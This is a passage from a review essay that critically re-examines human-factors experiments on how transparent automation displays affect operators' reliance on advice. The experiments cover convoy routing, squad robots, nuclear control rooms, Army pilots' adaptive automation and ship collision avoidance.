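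The timing of the answers also casts doubt on how much the recommendations helped. When people gave their final answer before any recommendation appeared, they were right 64 per cent of the time in the recommendation condition and 55 per cent in the information-only condition, although both displays had offered the same kind of help up to that point. People changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in only 16 of 408 decisions. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from something other than the recommendations, such as chance.

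### When the advice is wrong

Recommendations may do the most harm in the rare cases where they are wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Some had a status display, some had a command display and some had neither. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display. This drop in performance was particularly large with command displays.

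In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) found a similar risk when 32 airline pilots, in four groups of eight, had to choose an alternative airport after their destination closed. The system favoured Hanover but didn't account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no support. In the third group, which had no recommendations but saw coloured hints throughout the flight about possible problems at nearby airports, four pilots made the same mistake. Three did so in the fourth group, which had the hints during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began. Only the difference between recommendations alone and no support was statistically significant, and the groups were very small.

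Information without a recommendation can still steer people. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe. The order in which people see the information and the recommendation may also matter. Pilots who had both kinds of support could assess the surrounding airports before they saw a recommendation, and in a medical emergency several used it to confirm a plan they had already made. The students in the vehicle task saw the graphs and the recommendation together, so Gegoff and colleagues could not test whether people would use advice better after first studying the information on their own.

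### A change of task on the same display

In one block of the vehicle experiment, students judge a proposal, and in the other they choose without one. The graphs and the kinds of error in them stay the same, so any difference in how much the graphs help could be attributed to the change of task. When researchers compare a planning display with a robot's status screen, a difference could also come from a redesigned explanation. The experiment found no difference in the benefit of the graphs between the blocks.

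The change was quite small, though. In both blocks, participants chose between two vehicles and got immediate feedback, and on many missions the graphs almost gave the answer. Gegoff and colleagues say this kind of information could be considered a low degree of automation, since the system has already analysed the figures. They also note that people who supervise an agent's actions may need other forms of transparency, such as a clear signal when the agent changes mode.

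The experiment also used only one visual style. Gegoff and colleagues attribute people's speed with the high-information screen to its simple symbols, and suggest that the text and complex graphics in some other vehicle studies may take more effort to read. If so, a wordier version of the same explanation could take more time to read than it saves, particularly for people who also have to choose without advice.

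## Army ground robots: routing a convoy and watching a squad robot

In the vehicle experiments, people could always check the agent's figures against a map. Two experiments on routing a convoy varied how much the map showed. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that an agent's reasons helped people who knew little about their surroundings but made little difference to people who knew more. Members of the same group also used the SAT model to study people who only watched a robot and had no proposals to judge.

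### Accepting or rejecting a detour

Participants supervised three vehicles crossing a simulated city: their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. Whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a bomb, fog or heavy traffic, an agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour. Icons on the map marked the hazards, and a commander sent messages saying which were real and which had cleared. Each person made 18 decisions over three half-hour missions, and RoboLeader was right in 12 of them.

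Participants also searched camera feeds for hostile figures, ignored messages meant for other units, and answered the commander's questions, which tested their situation awareness. The route decision involved little time pressure. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, and the simulation then paused until they chose a route.

Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. The first group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. The second also learned the reason, such as a possible bomb. The third also learned the age of the report behind that reason, such as one, four or six hours.

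Suppose an icon marks a possible bomb, the commander says the area is now clear, and RoboLeader still proposes a detour. All three groups know enough to reject the proposal, but people who see RoboLeader's reason for it can more easily connect it with the commander's message. The age of the report could also help, since an old report is more likely to be out of date. But knowing that a report is six hours old isn't enough to determine whether the bomb is still there.

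Wright and colleagues treated accepting a wrong proposal as a sign of complacency. This measure is convenient, but it also counts people as complacent if they thought hard about the proposal and still accepted it.

### Reasons helped people catch bad advice

In the first experiment, the icons marked hazards on the current route only, and the experimenters told participants that the detour was at least as safe. People who received no reasons accepted 54 per cent of RoboLeader's wrong proposals. Those who received reasons accepted 19 per cent, but those who received both reasons and the age of the report accepted 44 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. All three groups accepted more than 90 per cent of the right proposals.

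The Australian experiments found the reverse. The fuller screen led people to accept more good advice but not to catch more bad advice. One possible explanation is that RoboLeader gave a hazard as its reason, and people could check this against the commander's messages, which did not depend on the agent. In the vehicle task, the only sign of an error was a mismatch between a graph and a map. The convoy participants also accepted almost every correct proposal even when they saw no reasons, so they had little room to accept more.

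The group that caught the most bad advice also gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings. Its ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 in the group given no reasons and 62 in the group that saw report ages. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was significant. An experimenter who chose the messages with the highest trust ratings would have missed the ones shown to the group that caught the most bad advice.

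Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overload people, but afterwards they gave more weight to ambiguity as the reason that showing the age of the report did harm. They suggested that people were unsure what to make of the ages and so deferred to the agent. They did not measure ambiguity directly, but overload seems less likely because people who saw the ages reported less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only reasons. However, these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

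The ages also seem to have affected people differently. Half of the 12 participants with perfect scores had seen them. Some people may have used the ages to spot outdated reports, while others may have found them confusing. The total number of correct decisions fell from 15.7 with reasons alone to 14.7 with ages, but the drop was not significant.

Situation awareness followed a different pattern. People who saw the ages noticed more of what was around them than people who saw reasons alone, and scores for predicting what would happen next rose slightly with each addition to the messages. Comprehension did not differ between the groups. Wright and colleagues suspect that people who saw the ages gave more attention to their surroundings and less to the route decisions.

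Decision times do little to explain these results. They averaged about 8 seconds in all three groups. Among people who accepted wrong advice, those given reasons alone accepted it fastest. Wright and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of complacency, but this group accepted wrong advice least often. Elsewhere, they interpret the same group's slightly shorter average time as a possible improvement.

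### When the map showed both routes

The second experiment used 60 new participants and marked hazards on the detour as well as on the current route. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same two experiments, describes this as complete information about the task environment. RoboLeader's explanations were also expanded to cover every icon affecting either route and to show how much weight the agent had given each one.

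| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on current route only** | | | |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
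| Right proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |

This time the reasons had no clear effect on how many wrong proposals people accepted, or on their correct decisions, trust or situation awareness. People who received no reasons now accepted only 17 per cent of the wrong proposals, so there were far fewer mistakes for the reasons to prevent.

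That cannot be the whole explanation, because people who received no reasons now rejected 31 per cent of the right proposals, up from 7 per cent in the first experiment. Reasons could have helped them see that these detours were sensible, but people who received reasons rejected 32 per cent.

The fuller map seems to have made people more sceptical of RoboLeader without making them much better at judging its proposals. Calculated roughly from the group averages, sensitivity (d′) without reasons was 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. Bias (c) moved from −0.8 to +0.2, from a strong lean towards agreement to a slight lean against it. Reasons raised sensitivity to about 2.2 in the first experiment but left it at 1.5 in the second. With the fuller map, people made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, only one more than if they had accepted every proposal.

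Wright concludes that the ambiguous report ages again appeared to encourage complacency, but the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. People who saw the ages accepted more wrong proposals than people who saw only reasons, but the difference was not significant, and their total score was slightly higher. They also made their wrong decisions faster (12.7 seconds versus 15.2) and spotted fewer threats on camera (about 40 versus 48), though both differences were borderline significant. The missed threats could equally mean that the messages took up too much of their attention.

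### Does the map explain the difference?

The people who received no reasons provide the cleanest comparison between the two experiments, because RoboLeader gave them equally little information in both. They accepted far fewer wrong proposals when the map showed both routes. This fits the idea that people depend less on an agent's explanations when they already have grounds to question it. According to Wright, the amount of information on the map made no difference to complacency when people had reasons without ages.

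One way to test the contrast is to compare the size of the benefit in the two experiments. Reasons cut the number of wrong proposals accepted by 2.1 in the first experiment and by 0.1 in the second. Based on the published averages and standard errors, this gap of 2.0 has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. For correct decisions overall, the benefit shrank from 1.6 to 0.1, but the margin of error is about 2.5, larger than the gap of 1.5, so it is uncertain whether the benefit to overall performance really differed.

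Even a solid contrast need not be due to the map, because other things changed with it:

- RoboLeader's explanation went from a single reason to a longer message with several hazards and their weights. People took longer to accept right proposals when they had these explanations. A one-line reason might still have helped them.
- The decision became harder. With hazards on both routes, people had to weigh one route against the other, where before they mainly had to find out whether a hazard was still present. Even people with no explanation to read took about three seconds longer.
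- The participants were different, and the experimenters did not assign them at random to one experiment or the other. On a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, which runs from 16 to 80, the second set averaged 36.8 and the first 39.9, where a higher score means a greater potential for complacency.

In the second experiment, the groups also differed by chance on the same questionnaire. People who received no reasons averaged 35.0, while those who received reasons without ages averaged 39.1. Each extra point was associated with about 0.28 fewer correct decisions, so the imbalance could have hidden a benefit of about 1.1 correct decisions, a large part of the 1.6 that reasons had added in the first experiment. This adjustment is crude and assumes that the questionnaire predicts performance equally well in every group, but it means that the small effect found in the second experiment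 is not good evidence that reasons had no effect.

The environment probably explains why people caught more bad advice on their own. It is less clear that the environment made the reasons redundant, because nobody saw the short reasons with the fuller map or the long reasons with the sparser map.

### Workload and eye tracking

Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, even though some groups received longer explanations. In the second experiment, average ratings fell slightly as the messages got longer, from 67 to 61 out of 100. The explanations may have saved people some of the effort of working out what the agent was responding to.

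The researchers also tracked people's eyes. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and long fixations, in which the gaze rests on one point, often go with deeper thought. In the first experiment, none of the eye measures differed between the groups among the 36 people with complete data. In the second, pupils averaged about 3.5 millimetres across in people who received reasons and 3.8 in those who did not. This suggests less effort with reasons, in line with the ratings. But the test across all three groups was not significant, and pupil size also depends on lighting and on the distance and angle to the screen.

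These measures were a poor test of how people used the explanations. The researchers averaged them over whole missions, which people spent mostly on other jobs, so the averages do not show whether anyone read RoboLeader's messages before deciding. Long fixations are ambiguous because, as Wright and colleagues note, they can also indicate a difficult search or daydreaming. Daydreaming is plausible here, since the experimenters dismissed five volunteers across the two experiments for falling asleep.

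### Watching the squad robot

In the experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the supply-carrying robot, people followed its progress on a display and answered questions about it.

Boyce and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests, with 15 students in each of three groups. The first group saw four icons that turned from green to yellow or red as the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications, ran down. The second group also saw zones on the map, coloured red for possible shelling, jammed communications or difficult ground, and green for favourable conditions. The third group saw all of this, plus the resource levels expected at the end of the route and fainter shading for zones the robot had marked as uncertain.

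The simplest display showed only status icons, so it did not contain the answer when the experimenters asked why a resource had dropped. People using it got 31 per cent of these answers right, compared with 86 per cent for people with zones and 79 per cent for people with the fullest display. Boyce and colleagues considered this comparison unfair and left such questions out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the averages were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A combined test found some difference between the groups, but follow-up tests did not locate it. Workload did not differ between the groups.

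Adding predictions and uncertainty to the zones made no detectable difference, and people's comments may help explain why. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people with the fullest version and 14 of the 15 with the simplest named the current status icons. Nobody named the predicted levels or the shading for uncertainty. People seem to have relied on the part they found easiest to use. Because the groups were so small, the researchers thought the experiment was best treated as a pilot.

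Later experiments had more positive results. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays. People had the best situation awareness and trusted the robot most when it showed its predictions as well as its plans and reasons. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) gave 60 people a second task, looking for threats in a virtual environment. People again had better awareness of the robot and trusted it more with the fuller displays. They also showed more of what the researchers call cognitive processing. Workload did not differ between the displays in either experiment.

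These gains are hard to compare with the convoy results, partly because the experimenters classified hazard information differently. In the convoy experiments, they treated hazards on the map as part of the environment, separate from the agent's reasons. Boyce and colleagues counted hazard zones as part of the robot's transparency because the zones helped to explain its behaviour. Their participants could learn about the zones only from the display. People who could also see the ground might have gained less from the zones, just as the convoy participants gained less from the agent's reasons when the map showed more.

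### What a watcher could do better

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2017), Army researchers' summary of work on the squad robot and IMPACT, states that performance improved as transparency increased. In IMPACT, this means that people chose the right plan more often. The squad robot takes the same route regardless of what the person watching it understands, so any benefit has to appear in something other than the route.

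The benefit could appear in what the watcher tells other people. In the scenario that Boyce and colleagues used, the soldier had to keep the rest of the squad informed about the robot. Explaining why its battery had drained would be part of that job, so the rise in correct answers from 31 to 86 per cent would matter in practice, even though the question was an unfair test of comprehension. It would show that people had learned a useful fact from the display, but not that they reasoned better about the robot.

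A good display might also free people's attention for other work, or take it away. The convoy experiments found small signs of both. In the first, people who received reasons raised about 16 false alarms on the cameras, compared with 21 for people who did not, and spotted as many real threats. In the second, people who received the longest messages spotted fewer threats than people whose messages left out the ages.

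The most important benefit of transparency may appear only when a person has to stop watching and act. If the robot fails or heads into danger, someone who has understood its plans might notice sooner and know what to do. Experimenters could test this by adding an unannounced failure near the end of a session and recording how quickly and correctly people respond. Asking people questions about the robot is not a safe substitute, because in the first convoy experiment, the people who saw report ages scored highest on noticing their surroundings but accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals as those who saw reasons alone.

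## Nuclear control rooms and Army pilots

Unlike the people who watched the squad robot, nuclear operators have to take over when automation fails. In the three simulator experiments from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency helped licensed crews when the automation ran single components, but not when an agent ran whole procedures and had its own displays. The crew's role also differed between these two cases. A later US Army experiment can test the effect of role separately, because it changed how much say pilots had over their automation while keeping the automation and its displays the same.

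### From single components to whole procedures

In the two component experiments, the displays showed the activity of five kinds of device, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk on their simulator research. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Interlocks block actions in safety-critical situations. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections do the same for values critical to safety. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

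Devices like these can hide a fault by making up for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and a controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the water level steady. An operator who sees only the level has no sign of trouble until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. If the display also shows what the controller is doing, the operator can notice the leak while there is still time to deal with it.

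The design of the display may have mattered even in the component experiments. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Licensed operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction. One interface showed the automation's activity explicitly, in graphics and words, while operators using the other had to infer it.

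The first Halden experiment found no clear difference in how well operators and automation performed together, but it identified specific changes the interface needed. The second found a clear difference. Skraaning and Jamieson probably later reported these same component experiments, although their account of the first is more positive. Either way, a disappointing result with one display does not rule out a benefit from a better one.

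The procedure experiment is probably the one from 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their talk. In that experiment, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent reactor power and did basic monitoring while conditions were normal. The operators supported the automation when systems failed. They had no experience of automation that actively controlled the whole plant. The experimenters also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios.

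The experiment found no benefit from transparency, but it could have missed a modest one because so many other things varied. The result therefore does not mean that transparency had no effect or that it made the crews worse.

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from component automation to agents. Whatever caused their result, this is sensible advice for anyone who plans to put a similar agent on a separate screen. But the result does not show that transparency fails with agents in general. In the first convoy experiment, participants caught more of an agent's bad proposals when they saw its reasons.

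### Why the benefit might have disappeared

One possible explanation is that the procedure agent's displays gave the crews less new information. Component devices work out of sight, so a display can show the crew information that would otherwise be hard to get. An agent that follows plant procedures takes steps that licensed operators already know, and many of its actions also show up in the ordinary plant readings. But the crews had never worked with such an agent, so they should have had more to learn from its displays.

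The operators' role may also have mattered. Operators who are running the plant can use information about the automation continuously, while those waiting for the automation to fail may need it only when they take over. By then, they need to know the state of the plant as well as the step the agent had reached.

The dedicated displays may instead have been the problem, because crews had to look away from the plant to read them. In the experiments van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, results varied with how well the main displays integrated the extra information.

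The crews may also have had no problem that transparency could solve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had fallen "out of the loop", meaning they had lost track of what the automation was doing. They looked for drops in situation awareness and performance, and used process experts' judgments, video recordings and interviews. They identified 17 probable cases, but after closer analysis they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. If crews kept up with the agent anyway, more information about it could not have helped them much. But the experiment varied transparency, so the displays themselves may have helped some crews keep up.

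These explanations make different predictions, which further experiments could test:

| Possible reason | Experiment | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had little to reveal | Show its activity on the ordinary plant displays | Still no benefit |
| Operators were only on standby | Have crews approve each step by the same agent, with the same displays | The benefit returns |
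| The information was in the wrong place | Move the same information onto the plant displays | The benefit returns, and crews look away from the plant less |
| Crews were already keeping up | Use scenarios in which crews without the information lose track | The benefit appears only in these scenarios |
| The agent displays were poorly designed | Redesign them, but leave them on separate screens | The benefit returns |

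More than one reason could be right. For example, operators on standby may rarely need the information and then fail to find it on a separate screen when they do.

It is unclear what a good display for a procedure agent would contain. Skraaning and colleagues, who also find the evidence for the SAT model unconvincing, describe computerised procedures that keep track of the current step, check that an operator has chosen the right component, and do calculations. It is an open question how much operators need to know about how these procedures work. Regulators and plant owners also need to trace the cause of a failure so that they can prevent another. A full log of the agent's decisions would help them, but it could distract a crew during a start-up.

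### Automation that asks or takes over

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues varied the operator's role and the transparency of the automation separately. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. The pilots did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, putting out warning lights within five seconds, changing radio settings when they heard their callsign, and pumping fuel between tanks.

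An automated assistant could take over any of these jobs. It estimated the pilot's workload from a model of how much the current jobs interfered with one another. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the assistant chose the job whose removal would help most, and when the estimate fell below a lower limit, it chose a job to give back to the pilot.

The researchers compared two ways to hand control between pilot and assistant. With voluntary handoff, a switch turned red to suggest automating a job or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot chose whether to follow the suggestion. With forced handoff, the assistant made the change itself and the pilot could not reverse it.

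In half of the blocks, pilots also saw a panel with their estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff, while in the rest they saw only the switches. Each pilot completed all four combinations in 10-minute blocks, in varying order, and answered SAGAT questions during each block. The assistant did most jobs at a fixed standard of 80 per cent, so automating everything was not always the best choice.

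Vogl and colleagues had expected the panel to lower workload and to raise situation awareness and trust. They concluded that it raised workload, lowered situation awareness, and had no reliable effect on trust. In their view, voluntary handoff without the panel was the best combination and forced handoff with the panel the worst. They therefore recommended that Army aircraft hide such information by default and let pilots agree to each handoff.

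### The averages contradict the conclusions

The published averages give a more favourable picture of the panel:

| Average | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection: what will happen next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Comprehension: what the situation means (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Perception: what is happening now (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
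| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 68 | 67 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 41 | 62 | 77 |
| Workload rating, NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Trust in the assistant's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

With the panel, pilots handled several jobs at once more efficiently, did slightly better with the warning lights and were much better at projection. The main exception was comprehension, which fell. Neither the NASA-TLX ratings nor the ratings pilots gave every 30 seconds during the task showed a reliable change in workload.

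The contradiction over workload probably comes from reversed scores. The researchers wanted higher numbers to mean more workload on every measure, so they negated the scores on which higher is better. Multitasking efficiency became about −0.63 without the panel and −0.80 with it. The researchers seem to have read −0.63 as better multitasking because it is the higher number, but it means worse multitasking. Their overall workload test found a significant difference (p = 0.002), but it combined ten measures into a statistical score with no natural direction, so a higher score need not mean more workload.

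The researchers report that two parts of situation awareness, comprehension and projection, were better on the screen without the panel. In the printed averages, however, the panel lowered comprehension and raised projection. Mislabelled columns would not resolve this contradiction, because swapping the labels would make the averages support the claim about projection but contradict the one about comprehension. The statistical analysis that separated the two displays also gave comprehension and projection opposite signs, consistent with the printed averages.

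These results therefore offer little support for the recommendation to hide the panel. But the large gain in projection may also be misleading. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with understanding the assistant. The projection scores for forced handoff without the panel average 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41, about the largest spread possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Scores of 1 for five of the 24 pilots and 0 for the rest would fit these figures. The spread was much smaller in the other three conditions, so the questions or the scoring may have differed.

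The evidence for voluntary handoff is also weaker than it looks. Pilots scored clearly higher on comprehension when they controlled the handoffs, but one question asked which jobs the assistant had recently taken over. Pilots who had handed over those jobs themselves could answer it by remembering what they had done.

The evidence on trust comes mainly from eye tracking, as questionnaire answers did not differ reliably between the handoff methods. While the fuel job was automated, pilots looked at it more if the assistant had taken it over by force. The researchers interpret this as distrust, but it might also reflect how often the assistant took over that job, or a reasonable wish to check an assistant that makes mistakes.

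### Did the panel help more with one kind of handoff?

On the projection questions, the panel raised the average score by 0.51 with forced handoff, when the assistant acted by itself, and by 0.18 with voluntary handoff. This fits the idea that people need transparency most when automation acts without asking, but not the idea that the nuclear crews lost the benefit simply because an agent had taken over and left them to respond to its actions.

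The two gains differ by 0.33, and a rough calculation from the published test gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.52. If the scores are accurate, 24 pilots were enough to show that the benefit changed with the handoff method, but not whether the change was fairly small or very large. If the odd scores for forced handoff without the panel are wrong, the change may not be real, and testing more pilots with the same faulty measure would not fix the problem.

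The radio scores suggest the opposite pattern. The panel lowered them by about 7 points with forced handoff and raised them by about 15 with voluntary handoff. Perhaps pilots who could choose used the panel to decide when to hand over the radio, while pilots without a choice just had one more thing to read. The 22-point difference between these effects has a margin of error of about 17 points, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measures tested (p = 0.069). The radio score may also partly reflect the assistant's own work.

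The panel lowered comprehension scores by 0.13 with forced handoff and by 0.03 with voluntary handoff. The difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. With the panel, workload ratings rose by about 1 point under forced handoff and fell by about 2 under voluntary handoff. The margin of error on this 3-point difference is about 5 points, so the panel's effect on workload could be the same with both handoff methods or differ by as much as 8 points.

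The panel also introduced a confound by letting pilots adjust, within limits, how the assistant made its decisions. If these settings worked during forced handoff, they were the pilots' only influence over the assistant. The panel could then have helped more in that condition because it offered control, and its information might have mattered less. Testing a panel with the same information but no settings would separate the effect of control from that of information.

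### What professional participants add and cost

The nuclear crews did their own job in a simulator of a whole plant. They knew the normal procedures and could use years of experience to notice when something looked wrong. Helping these crews is a harder test of a display than helping beginners, who may improve simply because the display teaches them the task.

The Army experiment used professional pilots, but Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator lacks the complexity, stress and stakes of flying. The pilots were used to dividing their attention and working with automation, but they learned this particular task on the day and had to score at least 60 per cent on each job before they could start. Few of them were in mid-career, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the panel's benefit changes with experience.

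Realism can also make results harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning give the example of a 1998 simulator experiment. Its designers believed that automation and the work around it are inseparable in real life, so they compared realistic scenarios with more or less automation instead of varying the automation within a single scenario. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by their degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by measuring how much the automatic devices and the operators had done, but different formulas could produce almost any classification. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the automation from the effect of the scenario.

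Professionals are also hard to recruit. In a 2002 experiment on automated procedures, most participants were engineers without operating licences, and they worked alone instead of in crews. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest this is one reason more automation did not affect how people handled failures. Researchers at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, used formerly licensed operators to check findings from earlier experiments, but whether novices can stand in for professionals is a separate question.

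In an experiment on crew performance, the sample size is the number of crews, because operators who work together influence one another's decisions. Eight crews of three therefore provide eight independent observations, not 24. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many crews, or about 96 pilots in the Army experiment.

Experimenters need fewer participants if each person or crew uses every display, as the Army researchers had their pilots do. This removes much of the variation caused by differences in pilots' skill, which is why 24 pilots were enough for a usable answer. But what people learn from one display can carry over to the next. A crew that has watched an agent's reasoning on a transparent display may be able to guess it later on an opaque one, which would make the benefit of transparency look smaller than it is.

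## Avoiding collisions at sea

Experiments in different fields usually differ in subject, task and display at once. Ship navigation allows a closer comparison because several groups have studied transparency for the same problem, keeping two ships from colliding. Under international rules, the "stand-on" ship keeps its course and speed while the "give-way" ship gets clear. If their paths cross, the ship with the other on its right gives way, usually by slowing down or turning right to pass behind.

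In one experiment, navigators interpreted the plans of an autonomous collision-avoidance system and understood the situation better when the display showed more information. In another, students chose which way to turn with advice from a decision aid, and they did no better when the aid displayed its confidence level.

### Reading an autonomous ship's plans

Shipping companies are planning ships that people supervise from control centres on land. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes a radar display, built up in three layers, for such a supervisor.

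In their example, the supervised ship meets another ship head-on. The first layer shows what the system has decided: a 12-degree turn to the right, the letters "GW" for "give way", and the planned track for the next 18 minutes. The second layer adds the system's analysis. It shows the ship on a collision course in red, another ship that affects the manoeuvre in orange, and the area where the supervised ship has room to move. The third layer adds the underlying data, including every object the system has detected and the status of its sensors.

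The designers started from the decision and worked backwards because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The SAT model instead leaves predicted outcomes until level 3. Here even the simplest layer shows where the ship will go, so any added information is mostly reasons and data.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, tested displays with this kind of information on 34 navigators, using 16 traffic situations, four levels of transparency and two levels of complexity. In low-complexity situations, the ship could turn in any direction. In high-complexity situations, something such as a buoy ruled out some of its manoeuvres.

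Situation awareness improved with transparency, and workload did not increase. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included the system's reasoning. The researchers warn developers to be careful about using such displays where time is short. A supervisor with 18 minutes of planned track ahead will probably have time for the extra reading, but one whom the system alerts at the last moment may not.

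### What complex traffic changed

Complex traffic lowered the navigators' situation awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency. Comprehension was the exception, as navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic when the display showed more.

The extra information therefore helped comprehension more in complex traffic than in easy traffic. The Australian experiments on time pressure found no interaction of this kind. The difference between easy and complex traffic plausibly arises because a navigator in open water can guess why a ship turns right to avoid another, whereas several manoeuvres might make sense when a buoy blocks one side and a second ship is close on the other. A display that marks the available room then saves the navigator from working out which manoeuvres the system ruled out. Part of the gain may also come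 from the measure itself if only the fuller displays contained the answers, as with some of the squad-robot questions.

The navigators' task was to interpret the system, and understanding it better does not necessarily help people intervene better. In the talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe (2023) listed the lack of any means of control as one limit on what transparency can achieve. The prepared situations also left out bad weather and technical failures. Information about sensors is most useful when a sensor fails, so these situations were a weak test of whether the third layer helps.

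*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a simulator study with nautical students and licensed navigators. The researchers tested transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations, and measured situation awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If that tendency is real, a supervisor could understand the ship's plan better and still be less likely to question it.

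### Choosing which way to turn

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave students a simpler job with more control. Each student steered one ship on a computer screen while another approached. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade advised a left turn, a right turn or no turn. The student had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a narrow or wide turn in either direction, or stay on course. The ships then moved for another six seconds, and the student received a score.

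Caskade gave each of the two turns penalties between 0 and 1 for passing close to the other ship, straying from the original course, and breaking the collision rules. It added up the penalties and recommended the turn with the lower total. The students' scores depended on the same three factors.

In the first experiment, 72 students each faced 40 scenarios, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of those 32, so its turn advice was 87.5 per cent reliable. The students were told beforehand which three factors Caskade used, but not how it combined them. Pharmer and colleagues treat this explanation as a form of transparency. They expected it to help most when Caskade advised a left turn, against the usual rule, because students would know that Caskade had taken the rule into account.

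Students followed 72 per cent of the correct turn advice (82 per cent of the advice to turn right and 61 per cent of the advice to turn left). They also followed 68 per cent of the wrong advice, so they were poor at telling correct advice from wrong.

The researchers wanted compliance to come closer to the aid's reliability, but matching the two is not ideal. Someone who followed a random 87.5 per cent of the advice, and otherwise turned the opposite way, would choose the right direction about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for someone who followed all of it. To do better than 87.5 per cent, people have to reject advice mostly when it is wrong, and an overall compliance rate does not show whether they do.

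### Why the explanation cannot take the credit

All 72 students received the explanation, so Pharmer and colleagues judged its effect by comparing them with the participants in an earlier study, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* by Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020). They concluded that explaining the algorithm had raised compliance.

The aid itself had changed, however. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the new algorithm took account of the collision rules and the old one did not, which alters the advice as well as the description of it. Suppose a left turn incurs penalties of 0.1 for safety and 0.1 for efficiency, and a right turn incurs 0.5 and 0.4. An aid that ignores the rules recommends the left turn, because its total penalty is 0.2 rather than 0.9. If breaking the rules adds 1 to the left turn's penalty, its total rises to 1.2 and the aid recommends the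 right turn. An aid that takes account of the rules therefore recommends a left turn only when the case for one is very strong. Students may have followed left-turn advice more often because they could see for themselves that it was good, and they might have done so without any explanation.

*Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), the team's first report of the experiment, supports this reading. It attributes the higher compliance to adding the rules to the algorithm. It also describes incentives as part of the change, so they are a third possible cause.

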